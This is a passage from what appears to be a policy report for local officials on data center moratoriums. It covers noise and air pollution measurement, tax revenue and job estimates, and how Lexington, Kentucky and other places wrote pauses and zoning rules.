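A useful survey records more than one number. Bray and Dominici recommend calibrated professional meters that log both dB(A) and C-weighted decibels, or dB(C), which retain more of the low-pitched sound. If the dB(C) reading is about 20 or more above the dB(A) reading, dB(A) alone cannot describe the noise adequately. The survey should also include:

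- a detailed frequency analysis, to find individual tones
- at least 72 hours of unattended recording, and ideally five to seven days including a weekend
- measurements at the property line, outside nearby homes and inside bedrooms
- a separate station to measure background noise
- records of the weather and of which equipment was running

For a proposed site, officials have to rely on a model. *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center* (2026) simulated low-frequency sound from a site in Beaver County, Pennsylvania, and predicted that noise could be significant close to the site and on the high ground on either side of a river. A map based only on distance would not show the effect of the slopes. Bray and Dominici expect noise models to have errors of 5 to 8 decibels at nearby homes, so a forecast of 50 dB(A) does not prove that a project will meet a limit of 55.

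A city can finish a good noise survey well within six months. Denver, which has about 50 data centers, could compare sites with different cooling systems, which Bray and Dominici consider the most likely explanation for differences in noise. Such a survey cannot show whether data center noise makes people ill. Studies consistently link low-frequency noise from other sources to annoyance, with weaker evidence for disturbed sleep, but Bray and Dominici found no health studies of people living near data centers.

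### Diesel backup generators

Diesel backup generators emit fine particles and nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs and help form ozone and more fine particles. Operators usually test each generator every month, for a total of 50 to 150 hours a year, according to *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025). Testing ten 2.5 MW generators for 100 hours each a year would emit about 12 metric tons of nitrogen oxides.

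State agencies generally issue the air permits for these generators. A site can emit much less than its permit allows. Vantage applied to install 40 generators of 2.75 MW each at its Sterling site, which is in an area that does not meet the federal ozone standard, according to the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (Virginia DEQ, 2026). Virginia has permitted more than 13,000 generators, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *New Study Highlights Public Health Impacts of Gas Turbine-Powered Data Centers*. Virginia Commonwealth University's *Northern Virginia data center air pollution rivals power plant emissions* warns that emissions could grow dramatically without exceeding existing permits.

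The industry replies that the generators rarely run. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition, which represents Google, Meta and other operators, cited a 2024 legislative study that called the generators a "relatively small contributor to regional air pollution," according to Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers* (2026). A new state law requires cleaner diesel generators at data centers that apply for air permits after July 1, 2026.

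Early monitoring in Loudoun County supports the industry's position, at least for ordinary days. The state placed sensors around the county's "Data Center Alley" after residents raised concerns about generators and turbines. Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Quality Analysis* (2026), which covers March to early August, reports that about 98% of hourly nitrogen dioxide readings at every location were below 20 parts per billion. The federal one-hour limit is 100. Dulles Airport had some of the highest readings.

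The sensors are not very accurate. Two were tested in turn beside an official monitor at a high school, and one tracked its readings poorly. But the official monitor also recorded low levels, so sensor error does not explain the low readings there. A larger limitation is that a few months of measurements during ordinary operation cannot show what would happen if hundreds of generators started at once during a blackout.

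### Gas turbines

Some developers install gas turbines on site because a grid connection can take years. Unlike backup generators, these turbines may run around the clock. The largest documented case is in Southaven, just south of Memphis, where a fleet of turbines powers SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data center. The fleet's capacity reached about 1.5 GW in May 2026 and 1.8 GW in July.

*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used satellite data to compare nitrogen dioxide near the turbines with levels on the same days and hours in the previous two years. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide within five kilometers rose by about half relative to the surrounding area. The increase was the most unusual among 656 US urban locations. It extended downwind, was strongest in light winds and grew as the company added turbines, all of which point to the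 turbines as the cause. Two nearby power plants could not account for it.

About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. No official nitrogen dioxide monitor operates there, and the nearest recently active one is 25 kilometers away. Satellites measure the gas in a whole column of air, so the study does not show how much people breathe at ground level or whether the area exceeds a federal limit.

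Qiang and colleagues also estimated that the fleet causes about 4.4 premature deaths a year, more than 80% of them outside Mississippi. This figure comes from models of emissions and fine particles rather than from health records. It nearly doubles, to 8.5, when a more recent study is used for the risk from fine particles. The modeling leaves out ozone and the direct effects of nitrogen dioxide, such as childhood asthma.

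The type of permit determines which pollution controls the operator needs. Mississippi treated the turbines as temporary mobile equipment, a category for planned stays of less than 12 months, and exempted them from the permits that a fixed power plant needs. A permanent plant at the same site must monitor its emissions continuously and use selective catalytic reduction, which removes most nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Turbines in the temporary fleet without this control emit about 0.46 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, compared with 0.04 for those with it.

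A moratorium in one city does little to protect residents from turbines across a state line. Memphis's October vote, for example, could not affect the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. But a city can ask any developer proposing a data center within its limits whether it plans to generate its own power, for how long and with what pollution controls.

Six to 12 months of monitoring can detect a large, continuous source like the Southaven fleet, especially if sensors were in place before it started. It can also show whether a neighborhood needs an official monitor, which is the purpose of Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Monitoring Project*. A year is too short to judge compliance with some federal standards, including the one-hour limit for nitrogen dioxide, because those standards use three-year averages. Officials may learn more about backup generators from operators' logs of when each engine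 ran than from a few sensors.

### Heat and land

The best measurements of how data center waste heat affects outdoor air come from the Phoenix area, where researchers drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centers between June and October 2025. Air downwind was on average 1.3 to 1.6 °F warmer than air upwind, and at most 4 °F warmer, according to Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). The researchers detected the warming up to a third of a mile away. Four sites in one hot region are a small sample, but comparing both sides of a site at the same time is a sound method that a city could repeat in a single summer.

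In a more alarming study that drew wider attention, researchers led by the University of Cambridge used satellite data to estimate that land around data centers had warmed by an average of 3.6 °F, with effects up to 6.2 miles away (reported in Fortune, 2026). Judge (2026) argues in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* that roofs and parking lots could explain the warming without any heat from servers. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which sells services to the industry, but the criticism is persuasive because most of the sites were small and the satellites measured surface temperature rather than air temperature.

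Land use is easier to establish, since site plans and property records show how much land a project would cover and what is there now. In the Potomac basin, data centers already have about 56 million square feet of floor space, and developers plan more than 100 million more. These totals understate the land used where sites also need substations, generators and parking. Officials can measure that area within weeks, but the council decides whether homes, farms or other businesses would be a better use of it.

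## Estimating tax revenue and jobs

Business groups and construction unions argue that a moratorium deprives a community of investment, construction work and tax revenue. Prince William County, Virginia, collected $465.9 million in taxes from data centers in 2025, about 20 times as much as in 2016, according to the county's *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026). The argument that data centers bring permanent jobs is weaker, especially in rural counties. Tax breaks can also offset much of what a state or county gains.

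### What a data center pays in tax

Property tax provides nearly all of Prince William's data center revenue. In 2025, $221.8 million came from real property, which includes land, buildings and most built-in equipment, such as generators and chillers. Computer equipment brought in $218.1 million, furniture and other business equipment $23.3 million, and fees and licenses $2.7 million. Governments can also charge sales tax when an operator buys servers, unless the state exempts servers. A city that owns its electric utility, as Lakeland does, also earns money from power sales.

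Computers lose taxable value quickly. Prince William County assesses them at 50% of their original cost in the first year after purchase and at 5% once they are five years old. At the 2025 rate of $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, $100 million of new servers would bring in about $2.1 million in the first year, but only about $208,000 a year after they reach that age. Data centers in the county reported equipment that had cost $21.1 billion but had a taxable value of $5.9 billion. A forecast that assumes the first year's tax will recur every year is therefore far too high unless the operator keeps replacing its servers.

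Operators now keep servers for about five to six years or longer, up from three to four. Prince William County expects this to make revenue more predictable. Keeping servers longer also means more of them will reach the age at which they bring in very little tax revenue.

The county has raised its tax rate on computer equipment from $1.25 in 2019 to $4.15 in 2025, and to $4.50 for 2026. Developers still added 621 MW of capacity in the latest year counted. Many of those projects were probably under way before the largest increases, so they are limited evidence of how developers respond, but they suggest that a county with an established market can raise the tax without an immediate halt in construction.

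Prince William's finished data centers have a capacity of about 1,925 MW, including an estimate for buildings whose tenants install their own equipment. That works out to about $242,000 in annual revenue per megawatt, or $24 million for a 100 MW site. The figure is rough because it includes taxes on vacant data center land, which the county assessed at $5.2 billion.

### From gross to net revenue: Dahlgren West

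In 2025, supervisors in King George County, Virginia, unanimously approved Dahlgren West, a 485-acre data center campus. Virginia Business reported that the campus should generate $100 million to $120 million a year in real estate and personal property tax once it is fully built.

The table starts with the middle of that range. For illustration, it assumes that the county refunds half of the tax on computer equipment and spends $5 million a year on roads, emergency services and other public costs. It also assumes that computers provide about 47% of revenue, as in Prince William.

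| Step | Annual revenue | Revenue per acre |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast at full build-out | $110 million | $227,000 |
| After the assumed refund | $84 million | $174,000 |
| After the assumed public costs | $79 million | $163,000 |

Even the last figure is high for a rural county. But the refund costs five times as much as the public services, so a council should examine the terms of any tax break at least as closely as the cost of roads. It should also ask how many years the campus will take to reach full size, since revenue will be much lower until then.

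A fair estimate would subtract the tax revenue the land could produce in another use. In Loudoun County, assessors value data centers at $858 per square foot, compared with $258 for general commercial buildings and $182 for offices, according to county economic development director Buddy Rizer in *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (2025). Few other developments could match a data center's tax revenue, though homes and other businesses may meet needs that tax revenue does not measure.

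### Loudoun County: high revenue and dependence

Loudoun has more than 250 data centers. Rizer reported that in 2025 they generated 38% of the county's general fund revenue on less than 3% of its land. The county expected $1.3 billion from them in 2026, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026).

Residents have benefited from lower tax rates. The county's real property rate fell from $1.285 per $100 of assessed value in fiscal 2012 to $0.805 in fiscal 2026, which Rizer calculates saves the owner of an average home $3,531 a year. Data centers probably don't account for all of the drop, because when home values rise, a county can lower its rate and still collect the same amount from each house. Loudoun's taxable residential property grew by 17% in 2022 alone. In 2026 the rate stayed the same, but county officials expected the average homeowner's bill to rise by about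 $141, Blue Ridge Leader reported.

Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a civic group's summary of the county budget, attributes 45% of local taxes and 69% of new tax revenue to data centers. The coalition describes a county strategy to stop this dependence from growing. It calls for slower growth in spending and for using "excess" data center taxes in place of new debt. Local taxes will provide $1.25 billion of the county's latest six-year construction plan, up from $903 million in the plan two years earlier.

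Forecasting errors are expensive for counties that depend on data center revenue. Loudoun once overestimated its revenue because operators, held back mainly by grid problems, upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected. The next year's cautious estimate was too low, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. Budget managers then proposed setting aside more than $70 million to cover shortfalls. At the revenue expected in 2026, a 10% shortfall would cost the county $130 million.

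County Supervisor Juli Briskman credits data centers with helping Loudoun fully fund its schools and build a $16 million crisis center. But she also said the county had "become fiscally over reliant on data centers" and asked the board to consider a pause, according to News From The States' *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026).

Loudoun County's board approved a moratorium on November 17, 2026, although the county had earlier concluded that state law did not allow a blanket one. Supervisors may be able to delay approvals without a moratorium, since every project now needs a special exception from the board. *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (Yurrita, 2026) reports a 10-month pause, while *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026) reports 12 months and says the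 pause also covers electrical substations. Existing data centers will keep paying taxes during the pause, so it puts future revenue growth at risk rather than the $1.3 billion the county already expects.

### What tax breaks cost

Virginia's local governments collect property tax from data centers, but the state exempts the industry's equipment from sales tax. *New evidence on data center employment effects* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) estimates that the exemption cost $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025. In 2026, the Virginia Senate proposed repealing it to recover $1.9 billion in state and local revenue. According to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*, Rizer objected that the industry had invested more than $200 billion in the state, largely because of the exemption, and that Virginia should keep its word.

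Across the state, the exemptions probably don't cost much more than the property taxes data centers generate, although opponents told Sowers that they do. Loudoun expects $1.3 billion from these taxes, and Prince William County's *Top Ten Questions Proposed FY2027 Budget* (2026) projects $549.7 million. The total of about $1.85 billion is nearly as much as the Senate hoped to recover, and other counties collect property tax too. But residents of counties without data centers help pay for the exemptions without getting the lower taxes that Loudoun homeowners do.

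The real cost of a tax break also depends on how many developers would have come without it. AIER's *Plan of Record*, a research plan that collects earlier estimates, cites the economist Timothy Bartik's finding that incentives change only about 12% of business location decisions. If that applied to Virginia's data centers, about $1.4 billion of the $1.6 billion would have gone to projects that would have come anyway. But Bartik studied businesses in general, and a sales tax on servers may matter more to a data center than to most firms.

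Good Jobs First, a research group that criticizes business subsidies, found an even worse deal in Illinois. The *Plan of Record* cites its estimate that the state's data center subsidies cost about $1.4 million per job, or roughly $475 million for 339 jobs and $5.4 billion of investment. If each worker paid $10,000 a year in state taxes, the state would need 140 years to recover the money from those jobs alone. Local governments would also collect property taxes, which would shorten that period for the public as a whole but not for the state.

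In Stafford County, Virginia, the main concern is when the revenue will arrive. A forecast for five approved campuses projects net gains of tens of millions of dollars a year by the mid-2030s, but the county's revenue in the next few years is uncertain. Potomac Local's *Stafford Supervisors Review Data Center Revenue Forecast* (2026) reports that supervisors were concerned about incentives for Amazon Web Services, though the forecast does not show that these incentives exceed the county's early revenue. A council should ask for yearly estimates because residents may put up with years of construction before the large payments arrive.

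Some officials now favor data centers but oppose subsidizing them. *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) reports that when Gov. Janet Mills vetoed Maine's moratorium to protect the project in Jay, she also signed a law barring state tax incentives for data centers.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Forecasts of thousands of jobs usually come from input-output models. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that these models estimate how many workers a project's spending would support, then add jobs at suppliers and at businesses where the workers spend their wages. The models count gross jobs, so a data center job filled by an electrician who left another local project still counts as new. A 2025 study cited by Urbano estimated that a data center project in Ohio could support nearly 9,700 construction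 jobs.

Recent studies instead compare what happened in places with and without data centers.

| Study | Comparison | Estimated effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and Zeng | Counties before and after their first data center, against similar counties without one | Total employment up 0.9% in the first three years and about 3.5% in the longer term |
| *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* | Counties with different growth in data center revenue since 1995 | Total employment up 3.9% by 2020 for a roughly 2.7-fold rise in that revenue |
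| Bahar and Wright | About 1,500 built facilities against 52 canceled projects | Roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county |
| Hicks | Texas counties, 2000 to 2024 | About 195 building jobs per data center, with no net gain in the information sector |

In a county with 100,000 jobs, Yue and Zeng's 3.5% increase would mean 3,500 jobs, at least 17 times Bahar and Wright's estimate. The estimates differ partly because Yue and Zeng count all employment, while Bahar and Wright's main results concern data processing and telecommunications. But a facility with 100 workers is unlikely to create 3,400 other jobs. Some of the growth probably came from additional data centers or would have happened anyway. Bahar and Wright found that counties with data centers were growing faster than others before the facilities arrived.

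Their comparison with canceled projects handles this problem well, because developers had considered both groups of sites suitable. But it depends on only 52 cancellations, and Bahar and Wright have had to revise their results. Site Selection's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* gives their earlier estimates, in which total private employment rose by 4 to 5% and wages by 3 to 4%. In the revised version, wages do not change. The employment estimate in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* falls to 2.6% and is no longer statistically significant when the study accounts for differences between states.

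A data center's effect on local employment depends more on its location than on its size. Yue and Zeng found that employment rose by about 4.1% in metropolitan counties but barely changed in less populous ones. Rural data centers often have fewer than 100 permanent workers and bring in specialists from elsewhere, according to Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers*. A rural council should therefore base its decision mainly on tax revenue and public costs.

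The evidence for construction jobs is better, though they are temporary. In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, Hicks found a gain of 195 jobs in nonresidential building but no clear increase for construction as a whole. Some workers may have moved from other projects. *Data Centers and Local Economies* found a large effect on construction employment through 2010 and a much smaller one over longer periods, which is consistent with most of the work ending when the buildings open.

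A pause hurts building trades unions immediately. Their members' data center jobs are temporary, like most construction jobs, so workers depend on a steady supply of new projects. Urbano reports that construction workers earn 20.4% more on average than private-sector workers overall. Virginia's finance secretary told state senators that about 80% of the past year's growth had come from manufacturing, employment and construction related to data centers, according to SWVA Today. Local chambers of commerce make a similar case about investment, as Milwaukee's business association did.

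Subsidy critics draw a different conclusion from the same evidence. Hicks argues that job creation cannot justify tax incentives and that governments should suspend them. *No Buildout for Billionaires*, Local Progress' policy guide for local officials, goes further, arguing that the promised economic benefits "rarely materialize." Tax records from Loudoun and Prince William contradict that as a general claim, but it is more accurate for permanent jobs in rural areas.

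### The cost of a one-year delay

A pause costs a community far less if it only delays a project than if it sends the project elsewhere. Suppose a 100 MW data center would pay $24 million a year, the Prince William average, for 20 years. With future revenue discounted at 4% a year, those payments are worth about $326 million today. If the project opens a year late and still pays for 20 years, they are worth about $314 million, a loss of roughly $12.5 million, or about half of one year's tax. If the project goes elsewhere, the community loses the full $326 million, minus the public costs it avoids and whatever another use of the land would pay.

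The risk of losing a project therefore matters more than the length of the pause. Local Progress notes that developers often seek approval for several sites at once and can switch if one community slows them down. Virginia developers are already looking farther south for counties with fewer restrictions, according to Virginia Business. If a project moves to a neighboring county, construction workers may be able to commute to it, but that county collects the property tax.

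A pause can also raise a county's expected revenue if it leads to better terms. Suppose that without a pause, the county would have refunded half of the tax on computer equipment for the first ten years. The refund would reduce the value of the project's payments from $326 million to about $281 million. If the county instead paused for a year and then refused the refund, it would expect about $282 million if the chance of losing the project was 10%. If the chance was 20%, it would expect only $251 million, less than if it had granted the refund without a pause.

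These figures apply only where a developer is ready to build. Places such as Boise and Larimer County, which had no applications for the large projects they paused, lose almost nothing immediately. They could still lose a project if a developer who would have applied during the pause chooses another community instead.

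## Extending a pause and writing permanent rules: Lexington

In June 2026, the Urban County Council of Lexington, Kentucky, which governs the city and the rest of Fayette County, adopted a data center moratorium and gave itself less than five months to write rules. In October, it extended the moratorium to October 31, 2027. Planners had produced a detailed draft of the rules by the end of July, but the council decided to take a different approach.

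### The June moratorium

In early June, the data center company DartPoints announced that it had bought a site in north Lexington from the printer maker Lexmark. The site had about 81,000 square feet of data center space, and its zoning already allowed that use. WEKU's *Lexington enacts moratorium on data center development* (2026) reports that the company planned to expand it for cloud and AI computing. DartPoints paid $29 million (Czar, *Planning Commission recommends tighter restrictions on future data centers in Lexington*, 2026). The sale did not need the council's approval, and Councilmember Liz Sheehan said members "found out when the public found out."

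On June 9 the council suspended its rules to introduce and pass a moratorium at the same meeting. The vote was unanimous, with no debate. Until October 31, the city would not accept zone change requests for data centers, review development plans for them or issue any permits they needed to operate, according to The Lexington Times' *Council temporarily halts data center development in Fayette County* (2026). Because the council governs the whole county, a developer could not avoid the pause by choosing land outside the city.

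The council also told the planning commission to write rules. Planners had already started writing some as part of a plan for the Blue Sky industrial area. That plan would have kept data centers larger than 50,000 square feet out of industrial zones. Sheehan said the council had always meant to finish by October. Mayor Linda Gorton supported the pause and said the city would not offer DartPoints public incentives.

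### Why the rules were not ready

Lexington's planning commission has 60 days to recommend a change to the zoning text after the council asks for one, according to the City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington* (2026). Section 100.211 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes sets out the procedure for such changes, and Mercer County's *Planning & Zoning* cites it for that county's data center ordinance. Lexington's project page does not specify which state law authorizes the pause itself.

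The existing code listed "computer and data processing centers," which had once operated much like offices. LEX 18's *Lexington planners recommend approval of new data center zoning rules* describes the staff's replacement, which would have prohibited data centers above 50,000 square feet everywhere in the county. Smaller ones would have been eligible for a conditional-use permit in warehouse and light industrial zones.

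The full commission voted on July 30, 51 days after the council's request, although its zoning committee had wanted to postpone the draft. After hours of public comment, the commission lowered the size limit to 40,000 square feet and added a 25 MW cap, a 30-decibel noise limit and a ban on evaporative cooling, according to Snyder (2026), in *Lexington planners add more restrictions for data centers*. Several members worried that they had not had enough time. Frank Penn blamed the council, which had also given them solar rules to write in the same 60 days.

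The 25 MW cap looks like a product of this haste. At the power densities Bommarito gives for hyperscale buildings, a building at the 40,000-square-foot limit would draw only 8 to 16 MW. It would need 625 watts per square foot to reach 25 MW, so the floor-area limit would usually stop a project first. The power cap could still be useful if servers become much denser.

The rules would also have conflicted with the project that led to the pause. DartPoints had long-term plans for 50 MW, twice the proposed cap, according to *Lexington council to hold another public hearing on data centers amid moratorium* (Snyder, 2026). The company's existing data center space was about twice the floor-area limit.

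The commission was responsible for only part of the delay. Its recommendations were due to reach the council on August 18, but the council did not hold its own hearing until October 6, when only 25 days of the moratorium remained.

### The October votes

After dozens of people spoke at a public hearing on October 6, the Lexington council voted unanimously to move ahead with extending its data center moratorium and making two changes to the zoning code (Snyder, 2026, *After packed public hearing, Lexington council to consider extending data center moratorium*).

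The extension needed two readings. On October 8 the council again suspended its rules, held both readings that night and approved the extension 11–0. It could have waited until its October 22 meeting, nine days before the deadline. The city's document list calls the extension a resolution, but news reports call it an ordinance.

On October 22 the council unanimously approved two ordinances (Czar, 2026, *Lexington council advances new data center zoning rules, extends moratorium to 2027*). One removed data centers as a primary use in six zoning categories, and in the other the council asked the planning commission to create a separate category for them.

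The first ordinance protects the city if the moratorium ends before the new rules are ready. Lexington prohibits any use that its code does not list as permitted or conditional in a given zone. New data centers would therefore remain prohibited in those six categories unless they were secondary to another use, such as an office.

The separate category would give elected officials more control over each project. A developer whose land was not already in the data center zone would need a zone change, which requires a council vote. The July draft would have relied on conditional-use permits instead.

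The moratorium remained in force in early December 2026. If the October 22 request started another 60-day period, the planning commission's recommendation would be due by December 21. The council would then have more than ten months to revise it, compared with about ten weeks in 2026.

### Extensions in Georgetown, Charlotte and Mattoon

Georgetown, just north of Lexington, also extended its moratorium in October. Its council voted unanimously to continue it through June 30, 2027, while officials consider new restrictions and a possible ban on hyperscale facilities (Czar, 2026, *Another Kentucky city puts pin in data centers*).

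Georgetown's extension ends four months before Lexington's, but its officials have a more specific proposal to decide on. In September, the planning commission for surrounding Scott County drafted an ordinance that would allow hyperscale data centers in heavy industrial areas. More than 100 residents came to raise concerns about water use, location and other issues, according to Hogsten (2026), in *Scott County planning commission drafts data center ordinance amid community pushback*.

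If Lexington prohibits large data centers and Scott County allows them, a developer could build a short distance away and Lexington would collect none of the property tax. Local Progress' *Data Centers Local Powers* (2026) recommends that officials coordinate with neighboring governments, though nearby councils may reasonably want different things.

Charlotte also needed more than its original 150-day pause. On October 26 the city council extended it to no later than October 18, 2027, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Lexington's first pause lasted 144 days. These cases suggest that five months is too short for a large city to write rules for a new type of development, especially if its council takes a summer recess. Local Progress recommends a pause of at least a year.

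A long first pause gives staff time but delays the next public vote on their progress. A council can avoid this by adopting a one-year pause and requiring a progress report after four or five months.

In Mattoon, Illinois, the moratorium renews each year until the council votes to change or end it, according to the City of Mattoon, so the city can't lose its protection by missing a deadline, as Lexington could have in October. But automatic renewal removes the pressure to finish a study, and it may create legal risk. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* warns that cities face limits on how long they can use a moratorium. California, for example, caps pauses under its interim zoning statute at two years.

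### Organizing the study

A study needs someone in charge who can get information from several departments. Jackson and Bernard recommend a task force of staff, experts and affected groups. Frederick County, Maryland, used a workgroup that held all its full meetings in public and recorded them, according to the county's *Data Center Workgroup Final Report*.

Lexington's planners could use the method of the Frederick workgroup's siting committee, which set criteria on subjects such as farmland preservation and green infrastructure before comparing them with maps of the southern part of the county. Choosing the criteria first makes it harder to draw a zone around one developer's land. Frederick County's *Data Center Workgroup Recommendations* reports that three areas totaling roughly 10,000 acres appeared suitable.

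Officials can use a checklist that the Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, D.C., published in September. *25 Questions for States and Cities to Ask During a Moratorium* (Balu 2026) covers what to ask, whom to involve and which policy tools are available. Balu intends it for use both during a pause and before a developer breaks ground.

Cuyahoga County, Ohio, which includes Cleveland, released its own guide in June. The county has several dozen data centers, and Cuyahoga County (2026) said developers were approaching more of its communities. Axios' *Cuyahoga County's new data center playbook* (2026) reports that the guide recommends asking about power demand, water use, grid upgrades, backup generators, jobs, infrastructure costs and closure plans. The guide also advises communities not to sign nondisclosure agreements, rely on verbal promises or accept a developer's economic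 forecast without independent review.

Building trades unions objected to the county's data center guide. Dave Wondolowski, who leads the Cleveland Building and Construction Trades Council, wrote to the county that the guide relied on partisan sources such as the Sierra Club. He said it left out evidence from New Albany, an Ohio city with experience of data centers, and dismissed construction careers as "just near-term" jobs. The council's *Wondolowski slams county data center guide* also criticizes the guide's support for moratoriums.

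Wondolowski has a point about sources, since a study that consults only opponents will persuade few people who disagree with them. But the guide's questions are useful to both supporters and opponents of data centers. Wondolowski says data centers provide permanent maintenance jobs that last for decades, and officials can check this by asking operators how many people they employ at existing sites.

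The local government should ask every developer for certain information in the same format. Jackson and Bernard recommend that developers disclose all the companies involved, including the final user of the site, and the expected energy and water use. They also recommend asking for median wages, because a few highly paid managers can raise the average. The American Public Works Association's *Data Center Development* adds outdoor lighting, solid waste and nighttime construction work.

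A city may have trouble getting these answers during a pause, because a developer with no active application has little reason to cooperate. The city can start with its own records and with utilities, then require full disclosure in any future application.

Lexington should set its schedule by counting back from the date the pause ends. In 2026, the council took 65 days from the draft's due date to its final zoning votes. At that pace, it would need a new draft by late August 2027. If the planning commission takes its full 60 days, formal review would have to start by late June. That would leave about eight months for research after the October votes, provided the council does not treat an early recommendation as final.

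The study should be published before the final vote. Jackson and Bernard suggest presenting its conclusions to residents and collecting their comments before the vote. Charlotte held two public question-and-answer sessions in late September, before its October hearing on the extension, and posted at least one of them online.

### Brookings' criticism of pauses

Brookings argues that a moratorium may quiet opposition for a while but cannot replace oversight, because data centers still need supervision after they open. It wants officials to use the pause to gather data, publish more information and bring legislators, companies and residents together.

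Lexington has done best at publishing information. It posted two versions of its draft rules, surveyed residents, opened an online forum and held hearings before both the planning commission and the council. Jim Duncan, the city's planning director, said the July hearing drew an unusual number of young people who did not live near a proposed site.

The evidence behind the July draft was weaker. According to LEX 18, the staff report included a national forecast that data centers will make up 9 to 17% of energy demand by 2030, along with general concerns about noise, emissions and water. The forecast cannot show how much spare capacity Lexington's utilities have. Officials could get better evidence from the former Lexmark site by measuring its noise and asking for its utility records.

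The pause also places no new duties on existing data centers, so Brookings' criticism is correct on this point. If state law allows it, Lexington could require these facilities to report their water and power use without waiting for the new zone.

Lexington could not have supervised the DartPoints expansion properly under its old code, which had neither a modern definition of data centers nor specific standards for them. The pause gave the city a chance to create the oversight Brookings wants. Whether it succeeds depends on the rules the council adopts by October 2027.

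Some officials may already have decided against large facilities. One told News From The States that residents "don't want these types of data centers in Fayette County, so we acted." If most of the council agrees, it could ban the largest facilities now and study only the smaller ones. Local Progress advises governments that can pass a ban to skip the moratorium. Brookings opposes that approach and warns that broadly written bans could harm the digital economy.

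### Size, location and distance

The table lists numerical standards from adopted rules, drafts and policy guides. The figures for transit stations come from AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use*, and the water threshold is an example from Jackson and Bernard.

| Subject | Standard | Place or source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | No more than 12,500 square feet | Groton, Connecticut | Adopted |
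| Floor area | No more than 40,000 square feet | Lexington | Planning commission draft |
| Power | No more than 25 MW | Lexington | Planning commission draft |
| Distance from neighborhoods, schools and hospitals | At least 1,500 feet | Lexington | Planning commission draft |
| Distance from major transit stations | At least 2,640 feet | Atlanta and Phoenix | Adopted |
| Noise | No more than 30 decibels at any hour | Lexington | Planning commission draft |
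| Server room inside another business | 10% of the main use or 2,500 square feet, whichever is greater | Lexington | Staff draft |
| Large water user | 7.48 million gallons a month | Jackson and Bernard | Example |

A size cap is simple to apply, but exemptions can weaken it. Under Lexington's staff draft, a 500,000-square-foot office complex could have a 50,000-square-foot server room without further review. That room would be larger than any data center the planning commission would allow. Limiting server rooms by absolute size as well as by percentage would prevent this.

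A 1,000-foot buffer around a single point covers about 72 acres, and a 1,500-foot buffer covers about 162, so the planning commission's change more than doubled the excluded area around each school or hospital. The total excluded land may grow by less, because buffers often overlap. Planners should map the result before adopting a distance, because a rule that leaves no eligible land is effectively a ban.

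The Atlanta and Phoenix rules have a different purpose. They keep data centers half a mile from major transit stations because homes, shops and offices can make better use of that land. Atlanta also bans data centers in the district around its Beltline, according to the AI Now Institute.

Frederick County's workgroup proposed a "floating zone," which is written into the zoning text but applies to a property only after officials approve it there. Developers could request it only for industrial land that met the workgroup's other criteria. Lexington could set up its data center zone the same way and avoid deciding in advance which properties to include.

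Requiring approval for each project takes longer. In Prince George's County, Maryland, a 2021 law let the planning board approve data centers without council review, but a task force later recommended stricter permitting with public hearings. Donald Slaiman, who represented an electricians' union on the task force, warned that developers might choose places with faster approval, The Diamondback (2025) reported. A council can reduce this risk by setting deadlines for its decisions and publishing measurable standards.

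### Noise, water, power and generators

Lexington's proposed 30-decibel limit is very strict. The Australian survey cited by Bray and Dominici recorded 52 to 58 dB(A) at 20 to 60 meters from a backup generator. If the lower reading was taken at 60 meters and the sound fell by 6 decibels with each doubling of distance, the level would still be about 34 dB(A) at 480 meters (1,575 feet). One generator could therefore exceed the limit even from beyond the required setback.

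Outdoor background noise in a city is also often above 30 decibels, so inspectors might not be able to tell whether a data center is over the limit. The final rule needs to specify where inspectors measure and how they account for other noise. It should also cover low-pitched hums. Jackson and Bernard recommend rules on how constant a noise is, along with regular monitoring and a process for complaints.

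Lexington's planning commission handled water more carefully by proposing to prohibit evaporative cooling instead of only requiring a closed loop. The ban might increase electricity use.

Some governments may prefer to set extra requirements for large water users. Jackson and Bernard's example threshold of 7.48 million gallons a month equals about 246,000 gallons a day. At the median rate for evaporative cooling in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a data center with about 32 MW of computing would use that much on average. A small town might need a lower threshold and a separate limit on daily use in summer.

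Electricity rules can require a developer to disclose its expected peak demand and, once the data center opens, its actual use. Jackson and Bernard also suggest that governments reserve the right to reduce a data center's power use during heat waves or emergencies. A city without its own utility may need state help to enforce such a rule.

Lexington's staff draft included requirements for where operators place backup generators and how they run them. A local rule could allow testing only on weekday afternoons, limit how many generators an operator tests at once, and require the operator to publish a log of running hours. State air permits usually govern emissions, so the city should check how much authority it has before setting its own limits.

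### Benefit agreements, bonds and penalties

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises money, jobs or other help to the area around a project. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) analyzes a collection of these agreements and calls best practices for data center policy still "nascent." Jackson and Bernard list possible terms, including job training, broadband, public health programs and investment in the local grid. They recommend giving directly affected residents a role in the negotiations.

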